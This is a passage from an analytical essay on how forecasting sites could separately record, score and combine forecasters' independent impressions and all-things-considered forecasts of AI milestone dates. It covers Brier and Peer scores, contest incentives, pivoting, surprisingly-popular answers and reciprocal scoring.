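The fourth screen shows her the crowd's median, 2030, and other people's reasons. Asked what she would bet on now and what moved her, if anything, she enters 2033 and selects "other people's forecasts". The site publishes this forecast under her username, but by default shows her impression only as part of the group's results, so that people with unusual impressions have less reason to hide them.

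The question's public page then displays two medians, one of current all-things-considered forecasts and one of the locked impressions that new users entered in the past three months. The second median excludes older impressions because they predate recent evidence, and the users who entered them can't answer blind again after seeing other forecasts. The page also gives the share of the new users who said they had already seen a forecast for the milestone. If nearly all of them had, readers shouldn't treat the second median as independent of the first.

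Small differences between the two medians won't mean much. If impressions have a standard deviation of ten years and 25 new users answer in three months, the median of their impressions has a standard error of about 2.5 years, assuming the impressions are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. The new users may also differ from earlier respondents.

Whenever a user changes her forecast, the site asks for the reason. "New evidence", "an argument" and "a mistake in my earlier reasoning" all change her current impression, and her all-things-considered forecast then follows. "Other people's forecasts" changes only the all-things-considered forecast. Here is how her record might look over six months if she always gives the crowd half the weight:

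| Month | What happened | Current impression | Crowd | All-things-considered forecast | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | First answers | 2036 (locked) | 2030 | 2033 | Other people's forecasts |
| January | AI systems do better than she expected on a new test | 2034 | 2030 | 2032 | New evidence |
| March | The crowd's median moves | 2034 | 2028 | 2031 | Other people's forecasts |
| May | She finds an error in her spreadsheet | 2036 | 2028 | 2032 | A mistake in my earlier reasoning |

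The site never changes her locked November impression of 2036. It stores her later impressions separately because she formed them after seeing the crowd forecast, which makes them less reliable evidence of her own judgement.

Keeping a current impression also protects her from counting the crowd forecast more than once. In January, a user who saw only her earlier forecast of 2033 might subtract two years for the test results and then move halfway towards the crowd again. She would end up between 2030 and 2031, but her intended method gives 2032. The same mistake could happen without any news. If she moved halfway when she first saw the crowd forecast and halfway again on each of her next two visits, the crowd would have seven-eighths of the weight, though she might still think she was giving it half. Metaculus has a "reaffirm" button for people who want to record that their forecast hasn't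 changed. That button could also show her current impression beside the crowd forecast, so that she sees how far she has already moved before she decides to move again.

Some users will choose the wrong label. Someone who shortens her timeline after talking to a forecaster she admires may sincerely select "an argument". The site could then ask, based on Barnett's test, whether she could defend the change without mentioning who else believes it. If she can't, the site would suggest "other people's forecasts" and leave her current impression unchanged.

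## Scoring and combining the two numbers

A site that stores both an independent impression and an all-things-considered forecast must decide which to reward. If it rewards accuracy on both, forecasters have a good reason to enter the same number twice.

### Why accuracy scores don't reward impressions

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the same squared gap that measured the forecaster with two published numbers:

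Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecaster's probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who says 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by entering the probability they really believe.

Some simpler formulas lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, where higher is better. Someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would expect to score 0.72 by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

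Suppose a forecaster's independent impression is that an AI milestone has a 20% chance of happening this year. The crowd says 60%, and she would bet on 40%. If she enters p, the Brier score she expects is

0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p² = 0.24 + (p − 0.4)²

Her best entry is her all-things-considered forecast of 40%, however the box is labeled. Entering her independent impression of 20% would worsen her expected score from 0.24 to 0.28. This penalty is the square of the gap between her two numbers, so it is trivial for people who nearly agree with the crowd and largest for those whose impressions would be most informative to readers.

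The outcome can show whether 20% was a good forecast, but only she can observe whether it was what she would have believed without other people's opinions. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward reports that nobody can check, such as reports of whether someone drank alcohol during a drug trial. In theory, many of them make honesty each respondent's best strategy if everyone else is honest too. Lehmann finds the evidence that they work in practice too sparse and weak to recommend them yet, mainly because respondents can't understand how most of them work.

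A site could ask for impressions and leave them unscored. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, participants on fixed pay reported what they had seen more truthfully than participants whose pay depended on how their reports compared with other people's. The second group soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. But honesty took no effort in that experiment, while forming a good impression takes a lot of work. A site that doesn't score impressions gives people no reason to do that work.

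Another option is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining the formula. In one study in Lehmann's review, people who had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those who were also told that honest answers would earn them the most said 47%. Lehmann warns that this assurance can be false and that respondents who find out may stop trusting the people who run the survey.

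A simpler remedy is to lock a forecaster's number before she sees the crowd's 60%. She then can't copy it, and a proper score rewards her for working out the best answer she can. The locked number still may not be a pure impression, because guessing what the crowd will say also improves her score.

The site also has to give the blind forecast enough weight. Metaculus normally averages a user's score over the life of the question, so each forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands. If the site hides the crowd forecast for the first week of a five-year question, that week counts for only 0.4% of the average. Metaculus's spot score avoids this problem because it counts only the forecast in place when the crowd forecast is revealed. Users could then have one record for blind forecasts and another for the forecasts they would bet on. Impressions they reconstruct later would stay unscored.

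### Peer scores and contributions to the crowd

Copying the crowd is a good way to score well without adding any information. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions partly for this reason. Its main measure of relative skill, the Peer score, doesn't solve the problem. It starts from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Peer score is the average difference between her log score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens:

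| Forecaster | Probability | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 80% | −0.22 | +58 |
| Omar | 50% | −0.69 | −12 |
| Priya | 40% | −0.92 | −46 |

Although the Peer scores add up to zero, they measure who was more accurate, not what each person contributed. Nina can't change the other two log scores, so she can raise her Peer score only by raising her own log score, and her best way to do that is to enter her all-things-considered forecast. Metaculus also points out that the crowd forecast has a positive Peer score because it beats most of the people who make it up, so someone who copies it will tend to get a positive score too. An older Metaculus formula compared each forecast with the median of the others, so copying the median scored roughly zero.

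A site could reward contribution by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without each person. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015) proposes measuring judges' contributions relative to the group and removing those who perform poorly. In a simple version, suppose three people's forecasts average 60% and the event happens. A fourth person who also says 60% earns nothing because the average doesn't change. If they say 80% instead, the average rises to 65% and the crowd's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.12.

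This removes the reward for copying but rewards exaggeration. Suppose the fourth person's impression is 40% and her all-things-considered probability is 50%. She wants the crowd's average to be 50%, so if she can see that the other three average 60%, she has to enter 20%. With nine others at 60%, even entering 0% wouldn't be enough. If she can't see the crowd, she can't do this calculation exactly, so measures of contribution also work better with blind forecasts. These measures are probably safer for choosing weights than for awarding prizes.

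### Contests that reward standing out

Prizes for the best forecaster create a similar incentive. If ten people all think an event is 60% likely and all say so, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If just one of them says 61% instead, that person has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, because they win if the event happens.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest have reason to differ from one another more than their evidence justifies, because being right is rewarded more when few others are right. Forecasters who mainly want to look well informed can instead have an incentive to move towards what everybody expected beforehand. In 2013 Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Phillip Pfeifer found that averaging competitive forecasts can be more accurate than averaging honest ones. An average of honest forecasts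 gives too much weight to shared evidence, and people who exaggerate their private evidence partly correct for that.

The forecasts in such a contest aren't independent impressions, though. How much people exaggerate depends on the prize and the number of rivals, so a reader can't easily infer what they believed.

GJ Open ranks forecasters by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Metaculus tournaments divide the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus says this is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, but with few questions it can reward gambling. Suppose someone's cautious forecasts would give a total of 20, while bold ones would give 50 or −30 with equal probability. The bold forecasts average only 10, but squaring the positive totals gives them an expected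 1,250, compared with 400 for the cautious ones. The bold forecasts would therefore earn about three times as much on average if the other totals stay the same.

AI questions make this worse because they are rarely independent. If AI progress is unexpectedly fast, dozens of questions may resolve the same way, and whoever gave fast progress the highest probability will score best on all of them. Metaculus sometimes changes the weights of highly correlated questions, which helps if its staff can tell in advance which questions will be correlated.

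### Track records for impressions

If readers use track records to decide how much weight each source deserves, as Grace argued, a record of all-things-considered forecasts can mislead them. Someone who always copies an accurate crowd will have an equally accurate record. A reader who gives her forecast extra weight because of that record is giving extra weight to the crowd, whose view the reader may already have counted. A record of her independent impressions would show that her accuracy comes from the crowd.

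One objection is that such records may make the impressions less independent. Once readers use the records to decide whom to trust, each forecaster benefits from letting a little of the crowd's view into her "impression", and nobody can detect it. This can happen without money or dishonesty. A record is harder to improve this way if the forecasts are made blind and then locked.

An accurate impression may also add nothing to a crowd forecast. Suppose the crowd's median is typically off by three years. One forecaster's impressions are typically off by four years, and because she relies on the same reports as everyone else, her errors have a correlation of 0.75 with the crowd's. A second forecaster's impressions are typically off by six years, but his errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's. With the best possible weights, adding her impression to the crowd forecast doesn't improve it, while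 adding his reduces the typical error from 3 years to 2.7. Readers who want to combine impressions therefore need to know both how large each person's errors are and how closely they follow the crowd's.

Readers who want a single number to act on should look at all-things-considered records instead. Someone with mediocre impressions who is good at judging whom to believe can give them a better forecast than someone with good impressions who ignores everybody else. But for readers who plan to combine several people's answers, Grace's argument holds, provided the records cover forecasts people made before seeing each other's.

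### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Track records take time to build. Some methods for combining answers don't need them and instead ask people what they think others will say.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority say no, because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, since both groups are about equally sure. But people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be in the minority. The average prediction of the yes vote is therefore higher than the actual yes vote. The correct answer, "no", is "surprisingly popular" because it gets more votes than people predicted.

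To see why this can work for a forecast, suppose forecasters vote on whether the evidence as a whole favours AGI by 2035. The best-known evidence points to yes whether or not the evidence as a whole does, so most of them would vote yes in either case, 90% if the whole favours it and 60% if it doesn't. They all know these percentages but not which case they are in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere in between, perhaps 75% on average. If 60% then vote yes, that is a clear majority but less than people predicted, so the method chooses no.

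Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions of the vote fell between 40% and 60%, leaving little room to overturn a majority. The artworks show how shared knowledge can mislead a group. Because everyone knows that expensive pieces are rare, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, and the majority verdict was right only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

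The method depends on people voting according to their own impressions. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital also expects most people to disagree with her. If she deferred to them, she would vote yes, and the count would no longer reflect what she knows.

The method also depends on people having some idea of how others would vote if a different answer were true. That seems reasonable for state capitals, but hardly anyone can know how forecasters would vote on AGI if the evidence favoured 2050. Suppose people hear so much from a few well-known forecasters with short timelines that they predict 75% will vote yes, but only 65% do, based on an ordinary reading of the evidence. The method would choose no just because people had misjudged their colleagues. Even when the method works perfectly, it finds the answer that the available evidence best supports, and that evidence may be misleading,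 as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, published in 2019, apply a similar idea to numbers. Each person gives their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, is

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess of others' estimates)

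If forecasters' medians for AGI average 2034 and their guesses of other forecasters' medians average 2031, the corrected date is 2034 + (2034 − 2031) = 2037.

A hypothetical example shows the reasoning behind the correction. Suppose the evidence that everyone shares points to 2028, but all the evidence together, including what each person knows privately, points to 2040. In a large crowd, the private evidence averages out at 2040. If each forecaster weights the shared evidence and their own private evidence equally, their forecasts average 2034. This is too early because averaging counts the shared evidence once for every forecaster.

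Each forecaster then guesses what the others will forecast. She knows that they have private evidence too, but she can't see it, so her best estimate of the date it supports is her own forecast. She therefore expects the others' forecasts to fall halfway between 2028 and her own. These guesses average 2031. The guesses are closer to the shared evidence than the forecasts are, so the gap between the guesses and the forecasts shows whether the shared evidence has moved the crowd's forecasts earlier or later.

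The minimal pivot corrects in the right direction but gives 2037, which is three years too early. In this model, the full correction is the gap divided by the average weight that the crowd gives to private evidence, here 3/0.5 = 6 years. In practice, nobody knows that weight. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes doubling the minimal correction, which gives 2040. In a large crowd that fits the model, twice the gap is the largest fixed multiple that never makes the expected squared error worse than the plain average's. The table shows what the same two averages, 2034 and 2031, would imply at different weights, with errors rounded to the nearest year.

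| Average weight on private evidence | Date that all the evidence supports | Error of plain average (2034) | Error of minimal pivot (2037) | Error of neutral pivot (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2046 | 12 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 2040 | 6 years | 3 years | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2038 | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 2037 | 3 years | 0 | 3 years |

Rilling compared the methods on twelve existing datasets, in which people estimated things like calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins, or predicted the winners of basketball games. Both pivots had smaller errors than the plain average in all twelve, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% in one of the coin experiments and by 5% for calories. On the basketball games, the only questions that involved forecasting events, it reduced the error by less than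 2%, and the neutral pivot reduced it by at most 3%. So pivoting has worked best where experimenters controlled what each person knew, which is not the case for AI timelines.

The model assumes that people weigh their evidence correctly and know roughly how well informed the others are, and the correction can fail when they don't. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, people's estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both shifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot therefore helped less with coins that nearly always landed the same way. Questions about whether an AI milestone will happen within a year could have the same problem when the right probability is close to 0 or 1.

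People can also misjudge one another for reasons unrelated to shared evidence. Suppose forecasters' own dates average 2034, which is correct, but they guess that others average 2031 only because the most talkative people have short timelines. The minimal pivot then introduces an error of three years. The gap is also subject to chance. With 25 forecasters, if the gap between a person's own date and their guess has a standard deviation of eight years, the average gap of three years has a standard error of 1.6 years, and doubling the correction doubles the standard error.

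On a site that displays the crowd forecast, people will enter it as their guess of what others will say, so the two averages are equal and the correction is zero. Deference also changes the result. If the forecasters in the example move halfway towards what they expect others to say, their forecasts average 2032½. With the same guesses of 2031, the minimal pivot then gives 2034 instead of 2037, which is only the average from before they deferred, so the original problem remains. Pivoting therefore needs blind impressions and blind guesses about others' impressions, and can't be done with all-things-considered forecasts alone.

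### Rewarding forecasts of distant dates

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is slow when the outcome is decades away. It can also distort the forecasts if the outcome would make the prize worthless. Lehmann's example is experts forecasting a global catastrophe, who have little reason to care about payments after it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2035 has a 40% chance, but that prize money would no longer matter to her in half of those cases. Under the Brier score, she gets her best expected score in the cases she cares about by entering 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%.

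Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems by paying people before anyone knows the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, aiming for the truth is also the best way to predict them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the stable "Schelling point", an answer people can settle on without communicating.

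Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one person always works hard, and that anyone who works hard will reach the same figure, only the careful answer remains stable. The second condition is hard to meet for AGI, because forecasters who work hard reach very different dates.

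The experiment in which reciprocal scoring matched scoring on actual outcomes had 1,284 participants and ten questions on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which resolved within four weeks. The two methods matched on people's median forecasts. On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions.

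Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters, not each other, and may have expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than themselves. Panels of similarly skilled experts might behave differently, and experts might also be better at colluding.

In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted how much various policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, but both the ranking and the agreement left their forecast of total deaths far too low. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the actual number had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

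A forecaster who wants both to be right and to win the prize should enter a date between her own estimate and the one she expects from the other panel. If her own estimate is 2039, she expects the panel to say 2033, and she cares twice as much about the prize as about being right, her best entry is 2035. This incentive does no harm in Karger and colleagues' model because the model assumes that forecasters have no evidence in common, which leads each to expect the others' average to match her own estimate.

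Pivoting works only because people who share evidence expect others to differ from them. In the pivoting example, people's own forecasts averaged 2034 and their guesses about others averaged 2031. If they cared only about the reciprocal prize, they would first enter dates averaging 2031. If they then realised that the other panel was doing the same, they would move closer to the shared evidence, and the average would fall to 2029½. Further rounds of this reasoning would move it towards 2028, even though all the evidence together supported 2040. Lehmann, and Karger and colleagues, both cite a theoretical result by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen that paying people for matching answers brings out common knowledge rather than what each person knows privately.

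Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team may be enough for an obscure article, but not for confidential information known to an employee of an AI company, or for an unusual judgement that most people would reject.

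### Scoring forecasts of the next few years

Questions that resolve soon let a site reward accuracy directly. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

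Both groups did badly, but the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well, so this question alone is weak evidence for trusting the experts more on AGI. If the true probability is 60% on every question, and one person always says 60% while another always says 40%, the expected difference in their average Brier scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 100 independent questions. Outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so the real number would be higher.

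Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to AGI. Someone could predict next year's test results very well by extending a trend and still be wrong about whether the trend leads to AGI. Scoring the early part of an AGI forecast doesn't help much either. If one person gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 15%, and it doesn't arrive by then, their Brier scores will be 0.006 and 0.023, which is very little evidence about who is right about 2040.

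Short-range questions are more informative if people who expect AGI at different dates disagree about them. A site could ask someone with a median of 2030 and someone with a median of 2050 to find developments in the next two years that one thinks likely and the other doesn't, then collect everyone's blind forecasts on those questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict one another's judgements. For AI timelines, a site could use accuracy scores for the short-range questions and reciprocal scoring for the distant dates. It could record independent impressions of the distant dates without scoring them.
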